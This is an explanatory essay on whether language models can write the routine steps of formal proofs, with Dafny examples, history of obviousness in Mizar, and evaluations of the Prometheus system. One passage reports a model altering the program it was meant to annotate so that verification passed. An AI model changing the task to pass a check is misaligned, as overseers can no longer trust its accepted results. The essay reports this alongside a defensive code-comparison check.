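# Can language models write the routine steps of formal proofs?

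## Why provers need steps that people find obvious

Formal verification is the use of a computer to check, step by step, that a program does what it should or that a theorem follows from its axioms. Engineers and mathematicians have practised it since the 1970s. *Dissect-and-Restore* (Wang, Guanciale and colleagues, 2025) reports that Amazon uses the verification language Dafny on critical authentication services. Formal verification still takes a lot of work, much of it tedious. An ordinary proof can leave out steps that its readers can fill in, but a formal proof must include every step that the software can't fill in itself. Many of these are routine steps that a human reader would accept without explanation. Language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it, already write ordinary code well, and researchers have started using them to write these routine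 steps too.

### Who supplies what

A specification is the formal statement of what a piece of code must do. For a single procedure, it consists of preconditions, which the caller must guarantee (say, that a list is not empty), and postconditions, which the procedure must guarantee when it returns. A person should write the specification, or at least read it closely. Wang and colleagues warn that if it doesn't capture what the developer meant, verification may still succeed for the wrong property.

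A program verifier, such as Dafny or Verus, tries to prove that a program's code meets its specification. It turns the question into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, an automatic logic engine that also handles arithmetic. The solver finds most of the proof alone. Where it gets stuck, a person adds annotations, which help the proof without changing what the program computes. One kind of annotation, the loop invariant, is a condition that is true before a loop starts and after every pass through it. Another, the helper assertion (written with the keyword `assert` in Dafny), is an intermediate fact that the solver proves first and then uses.

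In a proof assistant such as Rocq (formerly Coq), Lean or Isabelle, a person states a theorem and builds its proof with tactics, commands that each carry out one or more proof steps, and a small trusted program checks the result. Verter and Petricek (2024), in *Towards Mixed-Initiative Interactive Proof Assistants for Programming Language Theory*, describe the normal way of working as building the proof's structure by hand until an "auto" command can finish it. Their example is a tiny theorem, that adding two natural numbers in either order gives the same sum. The one interesting case takes a short paragraph in prose but eleven numbered lines in their prototype, some of which only split an "and" into its halves or join the halves again.

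### One missing line

The Dafny program below checks whether a value occurs exactly once in an array. It simplifies an example from *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026), a paper on getting language models to write annotations.

```
method OccursOnce(a: array<int>, key: int) returns (once: bool)
  ensures once <==> multiset(a[..])[key] == 1
{
  var i, n := 0, 0;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 0 <= i <= a.Length
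    invariant n == multiset(a[..i])[key]
  {
    if a[i] == key { n := n + 1; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
  once := n == 1;
  assert a[..] == a[..a.Length];
}
```

The line that starts with `ensures` is the postcondition. The notation `a[..i]` means the sequence of the array's first `i` elements, and `a[..]` means the sequence of all of them. For an array holding 0, 3 and −1 (numbers from *Dafny Collections*, course notes from the University of Maryland), `a[..1]` is [0] and `a[..]` is [0, 3, −1]. A multiset is a collection that records how often each element occurs, so `multiset(a[..i])[key]` is the number of times `key` occurs among the first `i` elements.

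The second invariant holds before the loop because `i` and `n` are both 0 and the first 0 elements contain no copies of `key`. Each pass checks one more element, adds 1 to `n` if it matches, and increments `i`, so the invariant still holds. When the loop ends, `i < a.Length` is false. The first invariant keeps `i` from exceeding `a.Length`, so `i` equals `a.Length`, and `n` is the number of copies of `key` in `a[..a.Length]`. The postcondition is about the number of copies in `a[..]`. Without the last line of the method, Dafny stops here and reports that it cannot prove the postcondition.

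A person can see that `a[..]` (everything) and `a[..a.Length]` (everything up to the end) are the same sequence without comparing their elements. In the solver's formulas, though, they are two different expressions, each the input to the function `multiset`. To conclude that the outputs are equal, the solver must first establish that the inputs are equal, meaning that the two sequences have the same length and the same element at every position. This is called extensional equality, or equality based on contents, regardless of how the collections are written.

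The solver does have that rule, but it cannot try the rule on every pair of sequences. Each general rule therefore comes with a trigger, a pattern of symbols, and the solver applies the rule to particular sequences only when that pattern occurs in the formulas at hand. *Example of Axiomatizaton and Trigger-based rewriting*, a set of notes from Portland State University, lists some of Dafny's sequence rules with their triggers. The trigger for the equality rule is an equality test between two sequences. Without its last line, the program above never tests whether `a[..]` equals `a[..a.Length]`, so the solver never applies the rule.

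Writing the assertion puts the test into the formulas, so the rule fires. The solver checks lengths and elements, which is easy, and concludes that the sequences are equal. Everything after that is substitution. For example, `assert xs == [xs[0]] + xs[1..];` splits a non-empty sequence into its first element and the remainder. The Portland notes list thirteen further facts about lengths and positions that follow from this line before the proof is complete.

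Dafny users often run into this. In *difference between multiset a a length and multiset a in dafny*, Jamesyyy had a condition on two arrays that worked with `a[..a.Length]` but failed with `a[..]`, and suspected that the two meant different things. Rustan Leino, the creator of Dafny, answered that they mean the same thing. He explained that the verifier sometimes proves that two collections have the same elements without concluding that they are equal, and that asserting the equality is the right remedy.

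The maintainers of Dafny explain in their FAQ why they don't build in such facts, using the nearly identical line `assert s[..|s|] == s;` (`|s|` is the length of `s`) as the example. They say there would always be more seemingly obvious facts to add, and that adding them would slow the tool down, make proofs unstable, and risk trigger loops, in which applying one rule creates new expressions that trigger further rules without end. The gap is therefore partly a design choice, and a better release of Dafny will not simply close it.

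### The kinds that keep coming back

Wang and colleagues attribute many of these obstacles to quirks of the tools, which become familiar once a user has met them. Six kinds account for much of what people write.

- Extensional equality, as above. In Verus, the documentation of the standard library, Verus' *vstd* (2025), recommends a dedicated operator, `=~=`, for proving two multisets equal.
- Unfolding a recursive definition. If `Sum(s)` adds up a sequence from the front, then `assert Sum(s) == s[0] + Sum(s[1..]);` applies the definition once. Dafny manages a level or two of this unaided, and often the trouble comes right after. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the unfolded formula mentions the first `end+1` elements with the last one removed, and the proof fails until someone adds that these are the first `end` elements.
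- Short inductions. Their loop adds numbers at the back while their specification adds them from the front. The totals obviously agree, but Dafny needs a lemma, a small separate theorem, whose proof by induction on length is one call to itself, `lemmaSeqSumExtend(ints[1..]);`, and one more slice equality. Textbook facts such as the handshake lemma, that the degrees in a graph add up to twice the number of edges, also yield to a short induction.
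- Set sizes. A set cannot have fewer elements than one of its subsets. Wang and colleagues, who print this with a strict inequality (true only if something is left over), had to add `assert |A-B| == 0;` to get it through.
- Termination. A proof that a loop ends needs a quantity that shrinks on every pass. In a loop from lecture slides at Purdue University, which copies a set by removing one element at a time from `ls`, the annotation is `decreases |ls|`.
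- Bounds. `0 <= i <= a.Length` in the program above is one. Another slide deck from Purdue University considers an array in which each entry is at most 1 smaller than the entry before it, and reaches the bound `a[j] - 3 <= a[j+3]` through three assertions, the first of them `assert a[j] - 1 <= a[j+1];`.

This list is not complete. In the slides with the set-copying loop, a method requires that the value 42 occur somewhere in an array. The caller has just created the array with 42 in it, but must still write `assert a[3]==42;` to give the prover a specific position. Still, the full list is short enough that Banerjee and colleagues got large gains from only eight reusable hints.

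### Attempts to define "obvious"

Logicians tried to define which steps a machine should accept without explanation long before language models existed. In *A Machine-Oriented Logic Based on the Resolution Principle* (1965), Robinson noted that a proof step had traditionally been something a person could grasp in a single intellectual act, and proposed resolution, a rule for computers without this limit. The limit is useful for software that checks proofs people write and read. Martin Davis took up the question of which inferences are obvious in a two-page paper, "Obvious Logical Inferences" (1981), and was still pointing a mailing list to it two decades later in *formalizing "trivialities"* (Davis 2003). In 1987 Piotr Rudnicki gave a definition of obviousness that also serves as an algorithm.

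A general premise such as "every man is mortal" has an instance for each man, such as "if Socrates is a man, Socrates is mortal". By a theorem of Jacques Herbrand, whatever follows from general premises follows, by simple propositional logic, from finitely many of their instances. The hard part is finding the right instances. According to Alama (2012), in *Escape to Mizar from ATPs*, an inference is, roughly speaking, obvious if at most one instance of each premise is enough.

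Mizar, a proof language that Andrzej Trybulec designed in 1973, works in this tradition. Its users write a claim, the word `by`, and the names of the premises, and a checker decides whether the step is small enough. According to Carneiro's *Reimplementing Mizar in Rust* (2023), the checker tries each general premise singly, then tries them in pairs, and then stops. Wiedijk's older *Mizar* describes a stricter limit, with roughly one premise per step open to instantiation. The restriction is deliberate. In a message on the Mizar mailing list, *what's new in mizar?*, a developer recalls that the team decided to be more careful after a colleague built a stronger checker. *Mizar Proof Structure*, on the TPTP website, describes the goal as accepting inferences that are neither too strong nor too simple for human readers.

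Alama ran into the restriction while translating computer-generated proofs into Mizar. One step had two premises. The first was that every L is a D, and the second was that for any x and y, if x is both an L and a D, then y is not a D. It follows that if x is an L, then y is not a D, but Mizar would not accept this in one step. Alama's explanation is that a single instance of the premises cannot prove it. By hand, however, applying the first premise to x and the second to x and y is enough to reach the conclusion. The refusal therefore fits Wiedijk's one-premise limit better than the one-instance definition. Alama wrote out the two instances as separate lines, and the checker accepted the rest.

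Neither definition matches what people find obvious. If everyone's father is older than they are, and "older than" is transitive, then your grandfather is obviously older than you. But the argument uses the first premise twice, once for you and once for your father, so it fails the one-instance test. Mizar's checker multiplies out polynomials automatically, and Carneiro's example is (x+1)² = x² + 2x + 1. The same method should accept (a²+b²)(c²+d²) = (ac−bd)² + (ad+bc)² without justification, though few readers would call that obvious. *Observations on Cognitive Judgments* (McAllester, 2004) gives an example from chess. Anyone who knows the rules sees that a king can reach every square of an empty board. A knight can too, but that is not obvious. A program that searches the 64 squares can check both claims about equally easily.

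### Five pages into eighty-nine

In 2004 Jeremy Avigad completed a formal proof, in Isabelle, of the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer among larger numbers. Avigad, Donnelly and colleagues (2006) report in *A formally verified proof of the prime number theorem* that the proof is about 30,000 lines long. The last five pages of the textbook argument became 89 pages of formal proof. They call that ratio abnormally high and give a more typical example in which two and a half pages became thirteen. They list "proving trivial lemmas" among the tasks that took the most work.

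Calculation with inequalities caused most of the swelling at the end. One step was to show that

(1 + ε/(3(C+3))) · n < Kx

given that n ≤ (K/2)x, that C is positive, and that ε lies between 0 and 1. A reader sees that the bracket is less than 2 and that twice (K/2)x is Kx, and moves on. In Isabelle the authors had to name the rules for adding, multiplying and dividing inequalities, and for each rule show that the relevant terms were positive. Their printed list of assumptions even leaves one out. If n and x are both 0, all the listed conditions can hold and the claim reads 0 < 0, so the step also needs Kx to be positive. Readers supply that without noticing, which is rather the point.

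Avigad, who takes responsibility for the paper's opinions, remarks that texts commonly call such inferences "obvious" and that it would be nice if proof assistants could recognize them as such. He did not think existing general methods would solve the problem. A complete procedure for real arithmetic could prove the inequality above, but inefficiently, and it does not extend to the logarithms and exponentials that fill this proof. He expected more from heuristics that chain backwards through the obvious rules. Someone would first work out why people find a step obvious, then write that reasoning as rules by hand. Using a language model instead is a bet that it can learn such steps from examples.

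### What a success rate counts

Researchers who test that bet on program verifiers mostly report a success rate, which is the share of test programs that the verifier accepts with the model's annotations within a stated number of attempts. This rate depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that solved each program with probability 0.2 on each independent attempt would score 67% with five attempts and 89% with ten. Real attempts are not independent, since a model can stay stuck on a hard program and can also use the verifier's error messages, but more attempts still raise the rate. Banerjee and colleagues allow ten attempts for large commercial models and five for the small ones they trained, so their results for the two groups are not directly comparable.

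A reader also needs the no-help baseline, the share of test programs that verify with all annotations removed and no model involved, to tell how much of the success rate is due to the solver. If the baseline is 30% and the success rate is 65%, the model succeeded on 35 of the 70 programs in every hundred that needed help, or half of them.

It is safe to try proof steps written by a language model because the prover normally rejects a wrong step, so a bad guess wastes only one attempt. An assertion in Dafny is a new goal that the solver must prove before using it, so a false assertion produces an error message instead of a proof. Dafny also checks that a loop invariant holds on entry and is preserved by each iteration. In proof assistants of the HOL family, which includes Isabelle's main logic, every inference reduces to a few simple primitive rules, however elaborate the tactic that produced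 it, as Harrison explains in *A Mizar Mode for HOL*.

An accepted answer can still be wrong in two ways. First, the model can change the question. Banerjee and colleagues caught a model replacing `b := a+1` with `b := a` in the program it was supposed to annotate. They now strip the annotations from each answer and reject it if the remaining code differs from the original. Second, the checker can be wrong. Mizar has no small trusted core, so a mistake in most of its code could make it accept a false theorem. Carneiro found four such bugs while rewriting the checker, though no proof in Mizar's library relied on them.

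## The argument that obvious steps should be easy for a transformer

Decades of research papers describe algorithms and prove them correct, yet very little of the code in use has a machine-checked proof. In *From Scientific Texts to Verifiable Code*, Wang, Scazzariello and Chiesa (2025) propose having a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, read such papers and write the verified versions. It would first translate the written proof into a skeleton, which states the main claims in the verifier's language without proving them. Then it would prove each claim by writing the many small steps that the paper's author skipped. Their argument has five premises.

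1. A written proof already contains the hard ideas, and turning it into a skeleton is close to line-by-line translation, which transformers do well.
2. A verifier can confirm that the skeleton leads to the theorem while taking the unproved claims for granted, so the details can wait.
3. The steps that an author skips need little thought. Otherwise readers would have needed an explanation, and the author would have written one.
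4. Transformers are weak at complex reasoning but good enough for steps that need little thought.
5. The skipped steps follow recurring patterns.

If all this holds, a model can turn a published proof into one that a verifier accepts, and people only have to check the specification. Because the patterns recur, Wang and colleagues also suggest training smaller, specialised transformers on them.

The skeleton is an older idea. *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (2022) describes a method for Isabelle in which a person or a model supplies an informal proof, a model turns it into a formal sketch, and conventional automated provers fill the gaps. The position paper uses a transformer for the gaps as well as the sketch, on the grounds that when an author leaves out a step, that is evidence the step is easy.

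But that shows at most that the step is easy for a person who understands the subject. Wang and colleagues concede that neither language models nor verifiers have a human grasp of, say, how one more edge affects a sum of degrees. The argument therefore has to rely on similar steps recurring, since a model that has seen enough of them might write the next one without that grasp.

### The handshake lemma in Dafny

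A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with edges joining some pairs of them. The degree of a vertex is the number of edges that meet there. By the handshake lemma, the degrees add up to twice the number of edges. Each edge has two ends, so it adds two to the total, and most people need no further proof.

The textbook proof is slightly more careful. It takes the set X of all pairs (e, x) where the vertex x is an end of the edge e, and counts X in two ways. Each vertex appears in as many pairs as its degree, and each edge appears in two. If a graph has vertices a, b and c and edges ab and bc, then X contains (ab, a), (ab, b), (bc, b) and (bc, c). The degrees are 1, 2 and 1, and both counts give 4.

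Wang and colleagues gave the statement and this proof to Claude Sonnet 3.5, which Anthropic released in 2024. The model usually wrote an outline that followed the proof, defining X and asserting that the size of X equals both the sum of the degrees and twice the number of edges. Dafny could prove neither assertion.

Take the one about degrees. Dafny's definitions can't use loops, so the sum has to be recursive: 0 if there are no vertices, and otherwise the degree of some vertex plus the sum for the others. The word "some" causes trouble at once. Leino (2020), in *Functions over Set Elements*, works through the simpler case of a set of integers. If a new element y joins a set, the sum should rise by y. That is immediate if the recursive definition happens to pick y first, but the user has no control over the pick. If it picks another element x, the proof needs a lemma that order doesn't matter,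 which Leino proves by induction on the size of the set:

```
Sum(s) = x + Sum(s - {x})              definition
       = x + y + Sum(s - {x} - {y})    lemma, for s - {x}
       = y + x + Sum(s - {y} - {x})    same elements left
       = y + Sum(s - {y})              lemma, for s - {y}
```

The third line needs its own assertion that the two sets are equal. Writing "pick any element" once in the definition and again in the proof causes another problem, because Dafny treats these as possibly different choices. Leino therefore recommends putting the choice into one named function.

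The main proof then goes by induction on the vertices. Removing a vertex v lowers the sum by the degree of v and removes from X the pairs that contain v. The informal proof leaves out a difficulty in this step. If we remove v but keep its edges, what remains is no longer a graph, because those edges are missing an endpoint. If we remove the edges too, the degrees of v's neighbors change. So the induction has to prove more generally that, for any subset W of the vertices, with the edges fixed, the number of pairs (e, x) with x in W equals the sum of the degrees over W.

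It remains to show that v contributes as many pairs as its degree. In the example, b lies on ab and bc and contributes (ab, b) and (bc, b), which are just the same edges with a b attached. Dafny doesn't conclude that the two sets have the same size, so this takes a second induction, on the edges at v. In Dafny it looks roughly like this:

```
ghost function Pairs(N: set<Edge>, v: Vertex): set<(Edge, Vertex)> {
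  set e | e in N :: (e, v)
}

lemma PairsCount(N: set<Edge>, v: Vertex)
  ensures |Pairs(N, v)| == |N|
{
  if N != {} {
    var k :| k in N;
    PairsCount(N - {k}, v);
    assert Pairs(N, v) == Pairs(N - {k}, v) + {(k, v)};
  }
}
```

N is the set of edges at v. The lemma takes out one edge k, calls itself on the rest, and puts k back. After the call, Dafny has established that there are |N| − 1 pairs without k. Wang and colleagues report that Dafny can't directly prove the seemingly obvious next step, that there are |N| pairs with k. The obstacle is extensional equality again. Dafny's maintainers explain in their FAQ that the verifier can't work out the size of a collection that could have any number of elements, so it needs the assertion in the last line before it can prove the claim.

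The other half of the skeleton, that X has twice as many elements as there are edges, needs an induction over all the edges, which uses the fact that an edge has two different ends, both in the graph. So a one-sentence argument turns into three inductions, a handful of set equalities, and usually a lemma about the order of summation.

The same textbook proof is much shorter in Lean. *The Handshaking Lemma* (2024), from ZIB, a research institute in Berlin, gives it as a chain of six equalities. The key equality applies a general lemma about counting pairs in two ways, which is already in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. The awkward part was proving that an edge has two vertices, which people would not normally think to prove. Mathlib represents an edge as an unordered pair, and a pair of that type may contain the same vertex twice, so the proof has to use the rule that no vertex is its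 own neighbour. Lean users discussed why this was surprisingly hard, and the discussion led to a proposed addition to the library. How many steps are missing from a textbook proof, and which of them are hard to fill in, depends on the tool and its library as well as on the text.

### Three lemmas, five runs each

Wang and colleagues tested the idea with a prototype called Prometheus, built on Claude Sonnet 3.5. It received the formal definitions and a proof in English. It first proved the main lemma using smaller lemmas, which it proved in later rounds. After each round it got Dafny's output and general hints, such as to try induction or check for extensional equality. For comparison, they also asked for the complete proof in a single attempt.

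Besides the handshake lemma, they used two other facts about graphs. The average degree lies between the smallest and the largest, and if a graph's vertices split into two groups with no edges inside either group, every cycle in the graph has an even length. The exact 95% intervals in the last column are not theirs but were calculated from the counts.

| Lemma | Single attempt | Prometheus | Plausible success rate for Prometheus |
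|---|---|---|---|
| Handshake | 0/5 | 4/5 | 28% to 99% |
| Degree bounds | 0/5 | 3/5 | 15% to 95% |
| Even cycles | 0/5 | 3/5 | 15% to 95% |

Five runs give very little information about a success rate. If Prometheus proved the handshake lemma only 28% of the time, it would still succeed at least four times in one out of forty sets of five runs. Likewise, a result of 0/5 is compatible with a true rate of up to 52%. Pooling the lemmas gives stronger evidence of a difference between the methods. If both were equally good, the chance of all ten successes coming from Prometheus would be about 1 in 10,000. Prometheus was better on these lemmas, but there were only three, all of them standard facts that were very likely in Claude's training data.

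We also can't tell from the comparison whether the two stages made the difference, because Prometheus had repeated attempts, error messages and hints that the single prompt lacked. The hints matter especially for the handshake lemma, because they name the trick that a newcomer to Dafny would be missing. People had also checked the definitions by hand after a language model drafted them.

The pilot included no small models, so the suggestion about smaller, specialised transformers was a conjecture when it appeared. Banerjee and colleagues later trained and tested models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. Large models have since handled much more than three lemmas. In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026), a ten-step workflow around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, produces complete verified graph algorithms.

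### The full system

In October 2025, a larger group that included the same three people published the full version of Prometheus in *Dissect-and-Restore*. Wang and colleagues explain it with a problem they call MaxSub, which is to find the largest sum of any contiguous run in a list of integers. For 4, −6, 5, 3 the answer is 8, from the last two numbers. Their program tries every run. An outer loop picks a starting point, and an inner loop extends the run one element at a time, keeping a running total and the best total so far.

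The specification requires that some run has the returned sum and that no run has a larger one. It adds up each run from the front while the loop adds at the back, which is the mismatch behind `lemmaSeqSumExtend`. For the run 2, 5, 3 the specification gives 2 + (5 + (3 + 0)), and the loop computes ((0 + 2) + 5) + 3. The lemma splits the last element off the sum, by way of the same fact for a shorter run:

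sum(2, 5, 3) = 2 + sum(5, 3) = 2 + (sum(5) + 3) = (2 + sum(5)) + 3 = sum(2, 5) + 3

A user can avoid this lemma by rewriting the specification to add from the back. Wang and colleagues advise against this because the rewritten version is harder to read and easier to get wrong. Their advice seems right, since a person has to check the specification, while the verifier checks the extra lemma.

The inner loop also needs invariants stating that some run attains the best total, that no run with an earlier starting point has a better one, and that no run examined so far from the current starting point does either. These invariants refer to the whole list, but the inner loop works on a slice of it, so the proof also has to translate between positions in the two. Each of these difficulties is manageable alone, but the leading models that Wang and colleagues tried could not handle them together, even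 with Dafny's error messages after each attempt.

Prometheus moves each inner loop into its own method with preconditions and postconditions, verifies the pieces separately, and has a model merge them back into the original program. It also splits the proof within each piece. If an assertion fails, Prometheus asks a model whether the assertion is true and whether a helper lemma would prove it. The model then writes only the lemma's statement and a call to it. Dafny checks that the rest of the proof succeeds if the lemma holds, and Prometheus then tries to prove the lemma the same way, perhaps with further helper lemmas. Each lemma gets two rounds of up to ten attempts, with less randomness in the model's output in the second round. If both rounds fail, Prometheus returns to the lemma that this one was meant to help prove.

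The main model was Claude Sonnet 3.7. The baseline used the same model with Dafny's error messages but without the decomposition, which is a fairer comparison than the pilot's single prompt. A program counts as solved if at least one of five runs succeeds.

| Test | Baseline | Prometheus |
|---|---|---|
| 90 short programs | 89 (98%) | 90 (100%) |
| 22 array problems | 15 (68%) | 19 (86%) |
| 13 array problems with altered specifications | 4 (30%) | 9 (69%) |
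| 8 harder problems, with proof outlines | 2 (25%) | 7 (87%) |

The short programs are the best evidence for the argument in either paper. Wang and colleagues kept only programs that Dafny could not verify without annotations, so the model deserves the credit for all 89. Most of these programs need fewer than four lines of annotations, and a large model given error messages is enough to fill gaps of that size.

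The array problems come from LeetCode, a site with programming exercises. GPT-4 wrote the programs and specifications, and Wang and colleagues kept the 22 whose specifications they had confirmed by hand. Prometheus solved 86% of these and the baseline 68%. The whole difference comes from the ten programs with one loop inside another, where Prometheus solved all of them and the baseline six. Both solved nine of the other twelve. The size of this gain is uncertain, because if the two systems were equally good, there would still be a one in sixteen chance that four programs solved by only one of them were all solved by Prometheus.

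Decomposition can also create routine steps. Wang and colleagues split each of eight nested-loop programs in three ways. Prometheus verified seven programs when the inner method received the whole list, but only five when it received just the slice, because it was often hard to turn a fact about the slice into one about the list.

The altered specifications come closest to testing obviousness. Wang and colleagues took 13 programs that the baseline had solved and changed only the specifications, for example by reversing the direction of a recursion or using more elaborate definitions with sets. The baseline's score fell from 13 to 4. Some of that fall is a selection effect, since the baseline may have solved some programs by luck the first time, but luck is unlikely to explain all nine failures. The four programs it still solved involved no arithmetic on the list. Prometheus solved nine of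 the 13. On the other four, it proposed lemmas to connect the specification to the code but could not prove them. A reader would accept such a connection at a glance, at least for a reversed sum.

### What the outlines concede

For the last test, Wang and colleagues wrote and verified eight harder programs, with 21 to 487 lines of annotations and up to eleven helper lemmas. They gave both systems an English outline of each proof because they judged the problems to be beyond the reasoning of the models of the time. Since both systems had the outlines, the rise from 25% to 87% shows the effect of decomposition. The abstract describes it as a gain "when integrating proof outlines", which is easy to misread as the effect of the outlines. Nobody ran the problems without outlines, so their contribution is unknown.

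The 87% also depends on counting a problem as solved if at least one run succeeds. Across all 40 runs, Prometheus succeeded 18 times (45%) and the baseline 6 times (15%). Prometheus proved two of its seven solved problems in only one of five runs, and it failed all five runs on the largest problem.

Having people provide the ideas fits the original argument, in which the published proof provides them. But the people who wrote these outlines had already finished a Dafny proof of the same program and knew which route the verifier would accept. Someone writing an ordinary research paper doesn't know that, so the test was easier than reading a paper and verifying what is in it. Given these outlines, Prometheus did a lot of the tedious work, often in smaller pieces than a person would use. For one problem it wrote 18 helper lemmas on average, while the human proof had five.

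### Why authors leave steps out

Authors skip steps for reasons other than ease. Some steps are long and dull, and others rest on a picture or a convention that everyone in the field accepts. An omitted step can therefore take far longer to formalise than the text around it.

*The Jordan Curve Theorem, Formally and Informally* by Hales describes a formal proof that a closed curve in the plane that doesn't cross itself divides the plane into an inside and an outside. One step of the standard proof for polygons is to start at any point off the curve and follow the curve closely, without crossing it, until you reach a chosen spot. This is easy to imagine but hard to explain to a computer. Hales avoided it by using only polygons drawn along the lines of graph paper, so that a token could move from square to square instead. Moving the token around a corner involved only three cases "up to symmetry",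 but justifying that phrase took nearly a hundred lemmas. Hales had to prove, for instance, that rotations and reflections preserve the number of edges that meet at a point. The lemmas took up about 3,500 lines, or about 6% of the 59,000-line proof.

This case also counts against the premise about skeletons. A line-by-line translation of the textbook proof would have included the walk, but Hales succeeded by changing the proof. He later regretted the symmetry argument and sketched a better one, which would still have taken at least a couple of days of hard work to formalise.

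*Grothendieck's use of equality* (Buzzard, 2024) gives an example from algebra. Extending the whole numbers to allow division by 2, and then by 3, produces the fractions whose denominators are products of 2s and 3s. Allowing division by 6 from the start produces the same fractions, and mathematicians treat the two systems as equal. In Lean they are different objects. An element of the first is a fraction built from fractions, such as (5/2)/3, while an element of the second is a plain fraction, such as 5/6. Buzzard had a formal lemma about systems built in one step, but it did not apply to the two-step systems he needed it for.

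Buzzard first made the obvious repair and proved that the difference doesn't matter, which took a series of tedious lemmas that had no other use. In 2019 Ramon Fernández Mir, then a master's student, found a cleaner solution by following a suggestion from Neil Strickland and using a different description of such systems. Fernández Mir proved the lemma for anything that fits the description, however it was built. Buzzard calls this new mathematics, though not difficult, and notes that it wasn't in the original proof on paper, so a skipped step can require a new idea.

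A general version of this objection predates language models. Many mathematicians and philosophers hold that a proof is rigorous if someone could routinely turn it into a formal one. Hamami replies, in *Mathematical Rigor, Proof Gap and the Validity of Mathematical Inference*, that nobody has given "routinely" a precise meaning, and that people who use proof assistants find the conversion is almost never routine. The premise that authors skip only easy steps is close to the view Hamami criticises.

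The best reply is that a long gap isn't necessarily hard to fill. A hundred lemmas about reflections are dull and much alike, and a model can write them one at a time. Recent projects support this. Josef Urban ran a language model in a long feedback loop on a 241-page topology textbook and had 160,000 formal lines by January 2026, more than 660 per page. One theorem took over 10,000 lines. Most of the project ran on a subscription costing about $100. Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, used 30,000 Claude agents to turn more than 500 pages of graduate-level combinatorics into 130,000 lines of Lean within a week. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, reports that AI agents proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in 11 days, using 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines. The known proofs of that theorem rely heavily on algebraic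 geometry, the field in which Buzzard ran into trouble.

Even Buzzard's first repair worked. It was tedious, but a model can do tedious work with little difficulty. The drawback is that the resulting proofs can be long. The Fermat proof is more than five times as long as all of Mathlib.

These projects show that large models can fill long gaps in proofs. The gaps may still have needed a good deal of thought, which a strong model could have supplied, and the projects are no evidence about small models. Fermat's Last Theorem also took more than writing steps. According to DAPLab, early attempts failed because agents lost track of their work and repeated each other's, until they shared a record of which theorems depended on which. *Reformalization of the Jordan Curve Theorem* (Guilloud, Gambhir and Chassot, 2026) reports another recent success, but it bears less on the question because the project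 translated existing formal proofs from one proof assistant to another, and those proofs had no skipped steps.

### Finding the missing step

Filling a gap in a proof is a separate task from finding it. Dafny's error message often identifies only the final claim that failed, and the missing fact may be several steps earlier. Wang and colleagues observed this with MaxSub. At first, Dafny reports little more than that it can't prove the postcondition, and a model can easily start in the wrong direction.

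A formal proof step can fail even when the mathematics has no gap. The Dafny FAQ describes a user who had a lemma that renaming the keys of a lookup table, with no two keys getting the same new name, leaves the table the same size. The user applied the lemma to a particular table and then asserted exactly what it guarantees. Dafny rejected the assertion, even after a line instructing it to assume that very statement, because it did not treat two descriptions of the renamed table as the same. Giving the construction a name and using that name in both places fixed the problem. Thinking about tables would not reveal this fix, and a published proof would not mention it.

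The reply is that a skeleton makes the search smaller. A failed proof of the handshake lemma gives one error message, while a skeleton of the proof gives two failed assertions, each a smaller problem. Splitting those further leads to the sizes of two sets, where there are few usual fixes and a wrong guess uses up one attempt. Finding a step also isn't always harder than proving it. On the one short program that the baseline failed, it found the key lemma but could not prove it, and Prometheus got stuck the same way on the altered specifications.

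The search depends on the model proposing true claims, and models are poor at recognising unprovable goals. Prometheus therefore uses a second model, OpenAI's o4-mini, to judge which claims are provable, so that it can abandon the rest early.

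## How far routine proof steps repeat themselves

Wang and colleagues suggested training small, specialised transformers because they expected skipped steps to follow recurring patterns. Anyone with a large collection of proofs can test this. If proofs repeat themselves, a program trained on many of them should be good at predicting what comes next in a new one.

### Bits per token

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words, symbols or pieces of words. At each position it gives every possible next token a probability. Cross-entropy measures how well these probabilities fit a text that somebody has actually written. For a text of N tokens it is

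H = −(1/N) × [log₂ p(t₁) + log₂ p(t₂) + … + log₂ p(t_N)]

where p(t₁) is the probability that the model gave to the first token, p(t₂) the probability it gave to the second after seeing the first, and so on. The unit is bits per token, and a lower number means a more predictable text.

Suppose the text is `intros H`, and the model gives `intros` a probability of 1/2 and then `H` a probability of 1/8. The first token contributes 1 bit and the second contributes 3, so the average, H, is 2 bits per token. A model that gave both tokens a probability of 1/4 would get the same score, and each additional bit per token halves that typical probability. *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (2018) describes this score as the fewest binary digits per token that could encode the text using that model.

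Measured cross-entropy depends on the model as well as the text. A model that misses a pattern gets a higher value, so the measurement is an upper bound on how unpredictable the text is.

### Rocq and HOL Light in 2018

Researchers already knew that program code is easier to predict than English, with typical figures of 1 to 4 bits per token for code and 5 to 8 for natural language. Hellendoorn, Devanbu and Alipour were the first to measure this for formal proofs, in *On the Naturalness of Proofs* (2018).

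Their Rocq corpus had 3,589 files from 17 active GitHub projects, totaling 9.8 million tokens. They trained their models on a random 90% of the files and tested them on the rest. The other corpus had 11,410 proofs from the proof assistant HOL Light, totaling 108 million tokens. These proofs are records of the primitive inferences that HOL Light carried out, not text that people typed.

The simplest model was an n-gram model, which predicts the next token from how often each token followed the same few preceding tokens in the training files. A second version added a cache, which keeps separate counts for the current file. The third was a recurrent neural network, the usual neural design for text before transformers.

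| Model | Rocq, bits per token | Rocq, top guess right | Rocq, typing saved | HOL Light, bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n-gram | 3.52 | 55.7% | 46.9% | 2.49 |
| n-gram with file cache | 2.28 | 70.2% | 63.0% | 1.28 |
| Recurrent network | 3.03 | 56.6% | 46.5% | 1.72 |

"Typing saved" is the share of characters a user would not have to type if an editor offered the model's top guess at every token. It is lower than the accuracy because short tokens are easier to guess. The plain n-gram figure for Rocq, 3.52 bits, is close to typical results for Java. The best model's top guess was right 70% of the time, but its 2.28 bits correspond to a typical probability of only 21% per token because it gave very low probabilities to a minority of tokens.

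In the Rocq corpus, adding a cache of counts from the current file helped far more than replacing the n-gram model with a neural network, even though an average file has only about 2,700 tokens and the training files have almost nine million. A good deal of what repeats in a proof is therefore local to its file or project, such as the same few lemmas and opening steps.

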